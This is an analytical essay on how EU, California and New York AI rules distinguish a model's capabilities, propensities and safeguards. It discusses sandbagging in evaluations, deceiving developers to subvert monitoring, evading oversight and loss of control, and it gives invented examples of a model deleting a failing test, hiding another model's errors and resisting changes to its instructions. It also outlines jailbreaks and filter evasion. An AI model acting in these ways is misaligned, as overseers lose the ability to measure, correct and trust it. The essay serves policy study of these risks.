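# How EU, California and New York AI rules separate model capability, model behavior and deployment mitigations

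## Three grounds for calling a model safe, and the laws in question

When a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google releases a more powerful AI model, it usually also publishes a judgment that the model does not make dangers such as a biological attack or a large cyberattack unacceptably more likely. Companies began doing this voluntarily and on their own terms, but governments have since written rules. European Union rules for the most capable general-purpose models (those that can perform a wide range of tasks, like the models behind chatbots) have applied since August 2025. A California law has applied since January 2026, and a New York law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

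A developer can judge a model safe on three grounds. It may believe that the model cannot do the harmful thing, or that the model could do it but tends not to. Or it may accept that the model could do it, and perhaps would if a user asked in the right way, and rely on safeguards to stop the harm. Each ground needs different evidence and fails in different ways, so readers learn little from a finding of "low" risk unless they know which ground the developer used.

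### Capability, propensity and mitigation

A *capability* is what a model can do when someone competent tries to get it to do it. Models often fail a task on a plain first request and then succeed after better prompting, more attempts, access to tools or some extra training. Evaluators call these efforts *elicitation*, and a test that skips them understates the danger. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), the EU's voluntary guide for developers, defines elicitation as technical work that systematically enhances a model so that evaluators can measure the full range of what it can likely attain. This definition is wider than common usage because it covers tendencies and effects as well as capabilities. Developers also often test a *helpful-only version*, a copy of the model without refusal training, because a refusal doesn't show whether the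 model could have answered.

A *propensity* is what a model tends to do. A model may be able to write a convincing fraudulent email but almost never write one unprompted. The Code's list of propensities includes a model's tendency to manipulate or deceive, resistance to having its goals changed, collusion with other AI systems, discriminatory bias and unreliability. Evaluators study propensities by putting the model in many situations and recording what it does, rather than pushing it as hard as they can toward one result.

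A *mitigation* is a measure that lowers risk. Some mitigations change the model itself, for example by removing dangerous material from the training data or training the model to refuse certain requests. Others leave the model unchanged and instead use software to filter its inputs and outputs, limit access to vetted users, or protect the model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up the trained model) against theft. Trained refusal is hard to classify because it changes the model's own tendencies, yet Samwald and colleagues list it among safety mitigations.

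An *affordance* is something that a model's setting makes possible, through its tools, its computing power or the way the developer releases it. The same weights pose a different risk when they run on a company's own servers, where the company can monitor users and cut them off, than when anyone can download them.

A developer can argue that a model's risk is acceptable because the model lacks the capability to cause harm (an *inability claim*), because it tends not to act harmfully (a *propensity claim*), or because mitigations prevent the harm (a *safeguard claim*). The Code's glossary has an entry for elicitation but none for these claims.

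An inability claim is the strongest of the three grounds while it holds. If a model cannot help with a weapon, it matters little who uses it, what they type or whether someone steals the weights. The claim may be wrong if testers failed to elicit the model's full capabilities, and it goes out of date when the developer improves the model or connects it to better tools.

Propensity claims depend on how closely the tests resemble real use. A model might also detect an evaluation and deliberately under-perform, which Samwald and colleagues include in their definition of deception. Such a model could look harmless on both propensity and capability tests by behaving well on the first and doing badly on the second. A low propensity for harm offers little protection against misuse, because the user supplies the bad intention and needs only the model's compliance. It matters more for harms that a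 model might cause without a malicious user.

A claim that safeguards make a model safe depends on the model, the safeguards and the attacker. It holds for attackers no stronger than those who tested the safeguards, and only where the safeguards are running.

### An invented example

This example uses an invented developer, model and figures. The developer has a set of tasks related to making a weapon, and decides before testing that a model able to complete 50% of them would be dangerous. It then tests the model on the same tasks under four conditions.

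| Condition | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No safeguards, skilled testers | 60% |
| As released, ordinary requests (the model refuses) | 4% |
| As released, determined attacker | 35% |
| As released plus an output filter, same attacker | 2% |

The 60% score puts the model over the threshold, so the developer cannot honestly argue that it lacks the capability. More elicitation could raise the score, but it could not make the model unable to do what it has already done. Only a fault in the test could overturn the result. For example, the answers may have been in the training data, the grader may have been lenient, or the tasks may be so remote from real weapons work that completing most of them would not help anyone build a weapon.

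The 4% score supports the narrow propensity claim that the model mostly declines when people ask in the ordinary way. It is not evidence that the model is unable to do the tasks. If the released model completes only tasks that it also completes without safeguards, refusals account for 56 of the missing 96 percentage points, and the other 40 are tasks that the model fails even without safeguards. This score is the most likely to mislead, because a developer could truthfully write "4%, against a threshold of 50%" in a public document. Anyone who finds a phrasing that gets past the refusals overturns the claim, and the determined attacker in the next test found one and completed almost nine times as many tasks.

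The model's 35% score is below the threshold, but it depends partly on the attacker. The score does support a modest safeguard claim, because refusal training lowered this attacker's result by 25 points from the model's unprotected performance. Another attacker with more time, a better jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the refusals) or the chance to retrain the model would get closer to 60%. The developer set its threshold for what the model can do, while the 35% score measures what one attacker managed to extract, so the two aren't directly comparable. A developer that wanted a threshold for the protected model would have to set and justify a separate one, including the margin it leaves for attackers better than its own testers.

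The 2% score is the developer's best evidence, but it comes with the most conditions. It supports a safeguard claim about the model, refusals and filter together, against the attacker tested. If that attacker prepared only for refusals, someone who knew about the filter might get past it by asking for the output in code or in pieces that each look innocent. The claim also fails for any product or customer account where the filter does not run. It fails if the weights are stolen, too, because a thief can run the model without the filter and train the refusals away, which makes 60% the relevant score again.

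Three of the four scores are below the threshold, but none of those three shows that the model is incapable. The developer could defend a claim such as that the model can do the dangerous tasks, that the developer relies on refusals and a filter, and that an attacker of a stated skill, working through a stated product, completed 2% of the tasks. From that claim, an outsider would know what to check, starting with the filter and the security of the weights. If the unprotected model had scored 20%, the developer could have claimed that the model can't do the tasks, and the outsider should have looked mainly at how hard the testers tried.

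### The laws and the Code

Three binding laws and one voluntary code bear on how developers make and report these judgments.

| Text | Whom it covers | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers of models with "high-impact capabilities", which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations of training compute; no revenue threshold | Applies from August 2, 2025; models already on the market by then have until August 2, 2027 |
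| EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | Signatories that provide models with systemic risk | Published July 10, 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with further duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Signed September 29, 2025; in force January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | The same two thresholds | Signed December 19, 2025; chapter amendment signed March 27, 2026; effective January 1, 2027 |

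The AI Act regulates many uses of AI, as well as general-purpose models. It defines *systemic risk* as large-scale risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced of these models. According to a summary of Article 55(1) by CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, assess and mitigate the risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models and their infrastructure secure. The Act uses a compute threshold to presume capability, as the European Commission explains in its questions and answers on the Code. That threshold is a tenth of the one in the California and New York laws, so a model can be subject to the EU duties but to neither state law.

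The Code specifies what "assess and mitigate" means in practice, which the Act leaves open. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, with more than 1,400 participants from industry, universities, civil society and governments. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. CSET described the benefit of signing as a "presumption of conformity", which seems too strong, because the Code's statement of objectives says that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Signing mostly gives companies a simpler way to show compliance and more predictable supervision.

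As of September 9, 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the 21 probably have no model covered by the Safety and Security chapter, which applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only that chapter, as it had announced on July 31, 2025, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). It therefore has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta said in July 2025 that it would not sign and is absent from the list, but it is still bound by the Act.

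California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act) and New York's RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) are similar. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), attributes this to a March 2026 amendment that gave New York the same compute and revenue thresholds as California and aligned some key definitions. Both laws concern *catastrophic risk*, roughly a risk of more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. Both also distinguish a "frontier developer", which has trained a model above the compute threshold, from a "large frontier developer", which also exceeds the revenue threshold. Every frontier developer must publish a *transparency report* when it releases a model. Only large frontier developers must also publish a *frontier AI framework*, a standing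 document on how they manage catastrophic risk.

Some details of the New York thresholds could decide marginal cases. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, the compute total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further training by reward) as well as the original training run. The revenue total covers the preceding calendar year and includes affiliates' revenue. The law applies to models developed, deployed or operated even partly in New York, wherever the developer has its headquarters.

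### Delays, amendments and federal preemption

The EU has not postponed its duties for general-purpose models. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since July 27, 2026, mainly delayed the deadlines for "high-risk" systems such as AI in hiring or medical devices (National Law Review, *EU AI Act Readiness*). The Commission has begun to use its powers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a November report that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents.

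New York is also keeping to its schedule. The state opened a registration portal on November 10, 2026, and large developers must register by January 1, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). No company owes a document under the RAISE Act until then, so the system cards (developers' public documents on a model's tests, risks and safeguards) that exist in December 2026 can be used to meet the Californian and European rules but not yet New York's. Illinois will start enforcing a similar law, SB 315, at the same time. SB 315 adds independent audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

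The larger uncertainty is whether Congress will preempt (override) the state laws with a federal one. It had not done so by early December. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists three main federal attempts in the past year: an executive order, a White House legislative framework and a proposed agency statement. None of them is a statute. The executive order, of December 11, 2025, directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.

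The federal bill closest to SB 53 and the RAISE Act is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on July 23, 2026. Section 9(b) would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas, which Broadband Breakfast lists as risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. These areas make up most of what the two state laws cover. The phrase does not make clear whether existing state laws would be exempt. On November 19 Trahan published an outline that would turn the clause into a floor, so that state laws more protective than the bill would survive. Ten days later, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted that she had not released the full text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises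 a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Democrats take control of both chambers in January. On December 2, Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) still described the states as acting in the absence of comprehensive federal legislation.

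## Capability in the legal texts

The EU and state texts all start from what a model can do. Under the AI Act, capability determines whether the heavier duties apply to a model. Under the Code and the California and New York laws, developers use capability to set the thresholds at which they must consider safeguards.

### How the AI Act defines systemic risk

The Act defines systemic risk in terms of "high-impact capabilities", and the European Commission's *Article 3* page gives both definitions. High-impact capabilities are those at least as strong as the most advanced general-purpose models have shown (Article 3(64)). A systemic risk is one that is "specific to" those capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale along the value chain (Article 3(65)). The impact must come from the models' reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public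 security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

Even a serious harm is therefore not a systemic risk under the Act if a much weaker model could cause it just as easily. Neither definition refers to a model's tendencies or the safeguards around it.

Under Article 51, a model enters the class if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act relies on a compute threshold of 10^25 operations and doesn't name the tests that would show high-impact capabilities. The threshold still stands in the July 2026 consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The preamble, on the Commission's *Recital 111* page, describes training compute as one of several "relevant approximations" of capability. It also states that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better after its release.

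The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter doubted that compute would remain a good approximation of capability. They had assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would carry the systemic-risk duties. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years, and suggested that the Commission explore capability-related thresholds. The Commission can add benchmarks to Article 51. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes condensing a model's scores on many benchmarks into a simple measure of general capability.

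Because the definition refers to the most advanced models, its threshold rises as they improve. Suppose two providers notify the Commission of models with identical abilities, one in 2025 and the other in 2027. The first model may be among the most advanced while the second is well behind, so the second provider has a better case for exemption, although both models would give a malicious user the same help. This makes some sense, since by 2027 that user could probably get more help elsewhere, but a model outside the class may still be able to do harm.

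### Contesting the classification

A provider whose model passes the compute threshold can argue that the model is an exception. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the provider should submit actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission also strongly advises including other information that bears on capability, such as training techniques, expected tool use and how much text the model can handle at once. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the argument, the provider must notify it again when the relevant facts change substantially.

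Providers can use this procedure to argue that a model lacks high-impact capabilities. If a provider concedes that its model has them but argues that filters and refusals remove the risk, the model stays in the class. Under the Commission's guidelines, mitigations, whether existing or planned, are "not suitable grounds" for exclusion, though the provider can count them toward its duty to reduce risk.

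The guidelines do not discuss propensity claims, which say that a highly capable model tends not to act harmfully. If the developer had trained that tendency into the model, the Commission would probably treat the claim as an argument about mitigations, but this is not settled. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Capabilities and risk tiers in the Code

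Once a model is in the class, its provider has to identify the risks it poses. Appendix 1.3.1 of the Code gives a non-exhaustive list of 14 capabilities that may be sources of systemic risk. The Code doesn't group them, but they fall roughly into three sets.

| Why the capability matters | Capabilities on the Code's list |
|---|---|
| It can cause harm directly | Offensive cyber operations; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) and similar weapons; serious and persistent infringement of fundamental rights; manipulation, persuasion and deception |
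| It extends what the model can do with its other abilities | Operating autonomously; learning new tasks; long-horizon planning; handling text, images and other media; using tools, including computers; controlling physical systems |
| It could weaken human control | Reasoning about itself, including knowing when it is in a test; evading oversight; replicating or improving itself or modifying its own environment; automating AI research |

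The abilities in the second row make a model useful, and few of them are alarming on their own. A model that can plan over long periods and operate a computer becomes more worrying if it can also find and exploit software flaws. A model that can recognise a test could do badly on purpose, which affects the evidence for every other entry. The Code lists deception here as an ability and in its separate list of propensities as a tendency, so a signatory has to consider both.

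Measure 4.1 requires signatories to define *systemic risk tiers*, levels of risk that they use to decide whether a model is acceptable. The tiers must be measurable and "defined in terms of model capabilities", and they "may additionally incorporate" propensities, risk estimates or other suitable metrics. A tier such as "can guide a novice through making a known pathogen" would fit this wording, but "deceives users in more than 1% of conversations" would not be enough on its own because it describes only a propensity.

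A signatory may use other criteria where tiers do not suit a risk, except for the four risks that every signatory must assess: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The rule seems awkward for loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model, because this danger depends at least as much on what a model tends to do as on what it can do. There is still a reason to start with capability, since a model that can't evade oversight is unlikely to escape it, whatever its inclinations. But once a model can evade oversight, a tier based only on capability gives little indication of how likely it is to try.

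Signatories choose the level of each tier themselves, but at least one tier must be above the model's current level. Each signatory must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far, and outline the safeguards that each tier would require.

One part of Measure 4.1 could blur the separation between capability and mitigations. Risk estimates can take safeguards into account, so a signatory might define a tier as a dangerous capability plus a high risk that remains after filtering. A model with the capability would then stay below the tier because of its filter. The wording appears to allow this, although it would fit poorly with the requirement to define tiers by capability. An outsider who reads that a model is "below the tier" would need to check whether the tier's definition counts safeguards.

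### The California and New York thresholds

The two state laws also start with capability, but in much less detail. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large frontier developer's framework must describe its approach to defining and assessing thresholds for whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* uses the same phrase. New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle these thresholds, while California requires them only to describe their approach.

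Both laws allow several tiers of thresholds. The next item in each covers mitigations, which the developer applies "based on the results" of the capability assessment. As in the Code, the developer first assesses what the model can do and then decides on mitigations. Neither law's threshold provision mentions propensity.

California and New York leave more to the developer than the Code does. Neither state's section lists dangerous capabilities, requires measurable thresholds, or requires a threshold that the model has not yet reached. Neither has a procedure like the EU's for arguing that a model above the compute threshold is too weak to pose systemic risk.

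The larger gap is that neither section sets an elicitation standard, so the quality of testing depends largely on the developer. A developer must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk, but the sections do not specify how skilled the testers must be, how much time they must get or whether they must have access to a version without refusals. A standard could still apply indirectly, because the framework must describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices. Both laws also require large developers to comply with their own frameworks, so one that writes an elicitation method into its framework must follow it.

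### What makes an inability claim credible under the Code

A low score is evidence of inability only if the testers tried hard enough, and much of the Code's Appendix 3 concerns how hard they must try. The Code requires at least state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises the risk that testers draw too little out of the model and the risk that the model deceives them, for example by deliberately under-performing (*sandbagging*). The suggested techniques include fine-tuning, better prompts, more computing time, better tools and scaffolding (software that lets the model work in steps, keep notes and use tools).

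Appendix 3.2 requires testers, at a minimum, to match the elicitation skill of the misuse actors in the relevant risk scenario and the way people will use the model. That use includes integrations the signatory has planned or considered, and known uses of similar models unless the signatory can rule out a similar use of its own model.

The first minimum depends heavily on the scenario. A scenario involving a novice with a chat window requires less effort than one involving a well-funded group that has stolen the weights and can retrain the model. Signatories write these scenarios themselves, so a scenario with only weak attackers lowers that minimum, although the general state-of-the-art requirement still applies.

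Sandbagging is harder to deal with. A high score usually shows that a model can do a task, but a low score may mean that it can't or that it held back. Fine-tuning the model on the task can help because the training rewards it for doing well. Evaluators can also read its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering), but this helps only if that reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. No technique in the Code can rule out sandbagging, and under-elicitation is one of the uncertainties that a signatory's safety margin has to cover.

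Appendix 3.4 requires that evaluators have adequate access to the model, including the version with the fewest safety mitigations, "such as a helpful-only model version, if it exists". A signatory therefore does not have to build a helpful-only version for this purpose. The Code suggests giving evaluators at least 20 business days for most risks and evaluation methods. It also requires an adequate engineering budget, partly so that staff can find and fix software bugs or refusals that might cause "artificially lowered capability estimates". The Code thus treats a refusal as an error when measuring capability, even if the developer wants the released model to refuse.

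Outside evaluators must have adequate access and resources too. A signatory must bring them in unless the model qualifies for the comparison route described below, or the signatory searched early and found no one qualified. After release, the signatory must give independent evaluators free access to the most capable released version and to a corresponding version with the fewest safety mitigations. Evaluators can then check whether a model that the developer describes as unable to do something can in fact do it but refuses.

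The requirements are lighter for models that are clearly incapable. Under the Code's recitals, a less advanced method is acceptable if it can conclusively rule out the risk. For instance, if a model fails undergraduate questions even after determined prompting, an elaborate study of whether it can help specialists design weapons would probably add little.

### Relying on an earlier model

A signatory can skip some of this work if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one that qualifies as a "safe reference model" under Appendix 2 of the Code. The earlier model qualifies if the signatory has taken it through the full risk assessment, found its risks acceptable and sent a Model Report (the Code's report on risks and mitigations) to the EU's AI Office. It also qualifies if it was on the market before the Code was published on July 10, 2025. In both cases the signatory must know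 enough about the earlier model and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

The new model must then meet three conditions for the risk in question:

- The signatory foresees no materially different way for the harm to occur.
- The model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The signatory may disregard a small gain in capability that does not materially increase the risk.
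- The signatory knows of no difference in capabilities, propensities, affordances or safety mitigations that would foreseeably increase the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to think that the risk has risen.

A signatory that meets these conditions does not need outside evaluators for that risk before or after release. If the reference model loses its status, the signatory has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

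This is a comparison between models, though it resembles a claim of inability, and it depends on why the reference model was judged acceptable. If the signatory accepted the reference model because it could not help with a weapon, the new model's lower scores support the same conclusion. If the reference model could help and the signatory relied on a filter, lower scores alone prove little, and the new model needs safeguards at least as good. The third condition covers this, but only for differences that the signatory knows about. The exemption for older models is weaker still, because a model released before July 2025 may never have gone through the full assessment.

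### A low score caused by refusals

In the earlier invented example, a model completed 60% of weapon-related tasks without safeguards and 4% when it was free to refuse, against a danger threshold of 50%. Suppose the developer reports only the 4% and concludes that the model is below the threshold.

A signatory of the Code could not properly use the 4% score to place the model below the line, because that score measures the model's willingness to answer, while the tier must concern capability. Appendix 3.2 requires testers to minimise under-elicitation, and Appendix 3.4 identifies refusals as a cause of low estimates. The signatory would therefore have to use the 60% score, treat the model as over the line, and justify its release on some other ground, such as a tested filter.

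A provider would probably also fail if it used a score lowered by refusals to contest its classification under the AI Act. The European Commission considers capabilities and does not count mitigations, and such a score reflects a mitigation rather than a lack of capability.

The answer is less certain under the state laws. On an ordinary reading, a model that completes 60% of the tasks with refusals removed has the capability, and refusals only stop some people from using it. But neither law specifies which version of the model a developer must test, so a developer could run a weak test in good faith and find no threshold crossed. That developer would violate its own framework if the framework promised tests on a helpful-only version. Both states also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This might apply to a developer that knew about the 60% and published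 only the 4%, but the prohibition exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

### A model that needs better tools

Suppose a different hypothetical model completes 20% of the tasks alone and 55%, with the same weights, when testers give it specialist software and scaffolding. If nobody can connect those tools to the product, one could reasonably argue that the model lacks the capability and the tools supply it, but the developer has to show that nobody can connect them.

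The Code classes the ability to use tools as a capability and access to them as an affordance, but evaluators have to consider both. If the signatory has planned or considered connecting this kind of software, or the misuse actors in its scenario could connect it, the testers must include it and 55% becomes the relevant score. A known difference in tool access that materially raised the risk would also disqualify the model from the comparison route, even if it matched the reference model on every benchmark.

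Tools may also appear after release, and a signatory must update its Model Report if they materially undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. If the signatory adds the tools itself, it must finish the new assessment before putting the change on the market. If someone else builds them, it has a reasonable time after learning of them to finish the assessment. An inability claim under the Code therefore holds for a model with particular tools, and the signatory must keep checking whether the available tools have changed.

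A recital of the AI Act also lists a model's tools among the criteria for placing it in the systemic-risk class, and the European Commission's guidance on AI agents describes autonomy and tool use as factors that can be decisive. A provider that won an exemption for a model without tools would have to notify the Commission again if adding tools substantially changed the facts behind that decision.

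The threshold provisions in California and New York do not mention tools. A developer must publish a new transparency report when it deploys a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, but it describes in its own framework how it decides what counts as one. A developer that adds new software without changing the weights might conclude that it has not created a modified version. The developer must review its framework at least once a year, but neither section specifically requires it to retest the model when better tools become available.

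## Model behavior in the legal texts

Capability tests do not show how a model will behave when nobody is trying to elicit a capability. The AI Act mentions model behavior only in its preamble. The Code lists ten propensities but gives signatories some choice about testing them. The California and New York laws cover model behavior mainly through their definitions of harm and of reportable incidents.

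### Alignment in the AI Act's preamble

The Act's articles define systemic risk by capabilities, reach and impact, but the preamble is broader, as the European Commission's *Recital 110* page shows. The recital lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks that international approaches have identified. A model is *aligned* with people's intent when it pursues what they actually want from it. The recital puts this risk next to intentional misuse, so the legislators were apparently thinking of models that go wrong by themselves as well as models that people abuse.

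The recital also lists factors that influence systemic risk, including a model's reliability, fairness, autonomy and tools, and how the provider releases it. Reliability and fairness correspond to entries on the Code's list of propensities. But the recital describes the risk as increasing with only two factors, capabilities and reach.

Recitals help courts interpret the articles but don't create duties themselves, so a provider can't breach recital 110 by failing to study its model's alignment. Any such duty would have to come from the general duties in Article 55. The recital has had more practical effect through the Code, which cites it as a basis for identifying risks and makes loss of control one of the four risks that every signatory must assess.

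### The Code's ten propensities

In Appendix 1.3.2, Samwald and colleagues list ten propensities as potential sources of systemic risk. The examples in this table are invented.

| Propensity | What evaluators might see |
|---|---|
| Misalignment with human intent | A user asks a model to fix a program that fails a test, and the model deletes the test |
| Misalignment with human values | A model asked to cut costs suggests reading employees' private messages |
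| Tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways | A sales assistant makes up a deadline to hurry a customer |
| Tendency to hallucinate, misinform or obscure sources | A model cites a court case that doesn't exist |
| Discriminatory bias | A model writes a weaker reference when only the applicant's name changes |
| Lack of performance reliability | A model answers the same question correctly in the morning and wrongly in the afternoon |
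| Lawlessness | An agent that needs data logs in with a password it found by chance |
| Goal-pursuing, harmful resistance to goal modification, or power-seeking | An agent tries to stop an engineer from changing its instructions |
| Colluding with other AI models or systems | A model that checks another model's work hides errors to protect it |
| Mis-coordination or conflict with other AI models or systems | Two agents in charge of one database keep undoing each other's changes |

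Some of these are everyday product faults, which matter under the Code only where they could contribute to a systemic risk. Others, such as power-seeking, mainly concern people who worry about losing control of AI.

The definition of lawlessness refers to the duties that the law would impose on "similarly situated persons", because a model has no legal duties. An evaluator has to imagine a person doing the model's job and consider what that person would owe to others.

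The list doesn't specify whose intent counts as "human intent". A model that gives a fraudster exactly the help he wants is aligned with his intent but not with the developer's. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by defining alignment relative to a particular party. It calls a model developer-aligned if it robustly pursues the objectives its developers intend. A signatory could sensibly do the same, since the Code requires it to write those intentions down.

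The Code's list of capabilities includes evading human oversight, but its list of propensities does not include a tendency to do so. The propensity entries on harmful use and resistance to goal modification overlap substantially with such a tendency, and the list is not exhaustive, so a signatory that found the tendency in its model would find it hard to justify ignoring it.

### When a signatory must test propensities

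A signatory doesn't have to test for all ten. Under Measure 3.2, its evaluations must assess the model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects". Read literally, "and/or" would let a signatory satisfy this sentence by assessing capabilities alone. The same wording appears in the Code's provisions on elicitation and on monitoring after release.

Other parts of the Code narrow that choice. The evaluation methods must be appropriate for the systemic risk in question, and the glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose. Signatories must also do some open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviors. Under a recital, they should interpret every commitment in light of the objective to assess and mitigate systemic risk. For a weapons risk, a signatory could reasonably argue that capability tests are enough, because the intent to cause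 harm comes from a malicious user.

That argument doesn't work for loss of control. Appendix 1.4 describes the other three mandatory risks as risks from "enabling" something, such as a cyberattack or the manipulation of large populations, but loss of control can happen without anyone misusing the model. Of the eight possible origins the appendix names, three are tendencies (misalignment, resistance to goal modification and power-seeking), four are closer to abilities (self-reasoning, self-replication, self-improvement and autonomously creating or improving AI), and deception can be either. A signatory that tested only abilities would miss at least three. The appendix states only that the risk "may" emerge from these origins, so the list isn't a checklist, but the omission would be hard to defend.

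A signatory whose model seems well behaved must still assess loss of control. Evidence of good behavior can affect only the later judgment of how large the risk is.

Standard public tests would provide little of this evidence. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used AI models as judges to match 194,955 questions from six well-known benchmarks to the Code's capabilities and propensities. On average, 61.6% of the relevant questions in a benchmark tested the tendency to hallucinate and 31.2% tested lack of reliability. None tested the ability to evade oversight, self-replicate or develop AI autonomously.

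These figures probably exaggerate how much propensities are tested. More than half of the questions came from one exam-style test of general knowledge, and almost any factual question can show whether a model makes things up. The study also left out coding benchmarks and the purpose-built safety evaluations that developers run in-house. It still shows that a signatory couldn't assess loss of control by running the usual public benchmarks.

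### The model specification

Signatories don't have the same choice under Measure 7.1, which requires every Model Report to include a high-level description of the model's architecture, capabilities, propensities and affordances. A signatory that ran no propensity tests would still have to write something about propensities, though a paragraph might be enough because the description need only be high-level.

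The report must also specify how the signatory intends the model to operate. This covers the principles the model should follow, how it should rank different principles and instructions, the topics on which it should refuse, and the system prompt (the instructions the model receives before a user starts typing). OpenAI and Anthropic already publish specifications of this kind.

A specification records what the developer wants, which may differ from what the model does. Chan (2026) explains in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a policy brief for the research organisation GovAI, that the AI Office would still want a specification because it gives people a baseline for recognising deviations. Chan's example is an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the company withdrew after the model became sycophantic, contrary to its intended behavior.

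The Code doesn't state how detailed a specification must be. Chan argues that a specification must cover every intended behavior that could significantly affect systemic risk, as well as significant conflicts between principles, such as between honesty and withholding dangerous information. He notes that a former version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models had no principles on autonomy, which could matter for loss of control. If the AI Office suspects such a gap, he suggests looking for evidence of what was intended elsewhere, such as in the developer's advertisements or choice of evaluations. His interpretation of the requirement's purpose is plausible, but it does not bind the AI Office.

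No measure expressly requires a signatory to test whether the model follows its specification. A test for misalignment with human intent would come close, but a signatory could argue from the words "and/or" that such a test isn't always necessary. A signatory could therefore submit a careful specification and a short description of the model's propensities, and leave the AI Office to work out how much they differ.

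### Conduct in the California and New York laws

California and New York require developers to publish a framework and a transparency report, but these requirements never mention propensity. The states' thresholds concern capability. A developer's summary of its assessments must cover catastrophic risk but need not separate what the model can do from what it tends to do.

Behavior enters through the definition of catastrophic risk. Section 22757.11, in the State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), requires the deaths, injuries or damage to arise from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of these things:

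- It provides expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It engages in conduct "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The conduct must be a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is the same in substance. Both definitions exclude some cases, including information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model.

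The entries on unsupervised conduct and evading control describe what a model does, but neither separates the model's own tendencies from what a user tells it to do. A criminal could tell an agent to attack a hospital network and leave it to run unsupervised, but the goal would still be the criminal's. Even evading control can begin with a user who instructs a model to escape its developer's monitoring.

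A model's tendencies still matter under the definition, because it covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that the developer's activities will contribute to the harm. A model that often tries to escape control poses more of that risk than an equally capable model that never tries. However, the definition doesn't require anyone to measure the difference.

The laws come closer to addressing a model's propensities in their definitions of a *critical safety incident*, which a developer must report to the state. Three of the four kinds require actual harm, such as a death after someone steals the weights. The other does not require harm and covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. In California, the developer must report an incident within 15 days of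 discovering it. In New York, the developer has 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred or from learning enough to reasonably believe so.

Deception doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". Without this exception, developers would have a reason not to run such tests. But the exception appears to be narrow. If a model disabled a log during an ordinary coding test and then hid the fact, the developer might have to report it if the behavior showed a large enough increase in risk, because the test wasn't designed to elicit deception.

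As a result, the reporting duty may not cover the best evidence of a tendency. A developer might find in a dedicated test that a model deceives its overseers in a tenth of trials, and this alone would not be a critical safety incident, although a single act of deception during internal use could be. The developer would also have to notice that act, and successful deception is hard to detect.

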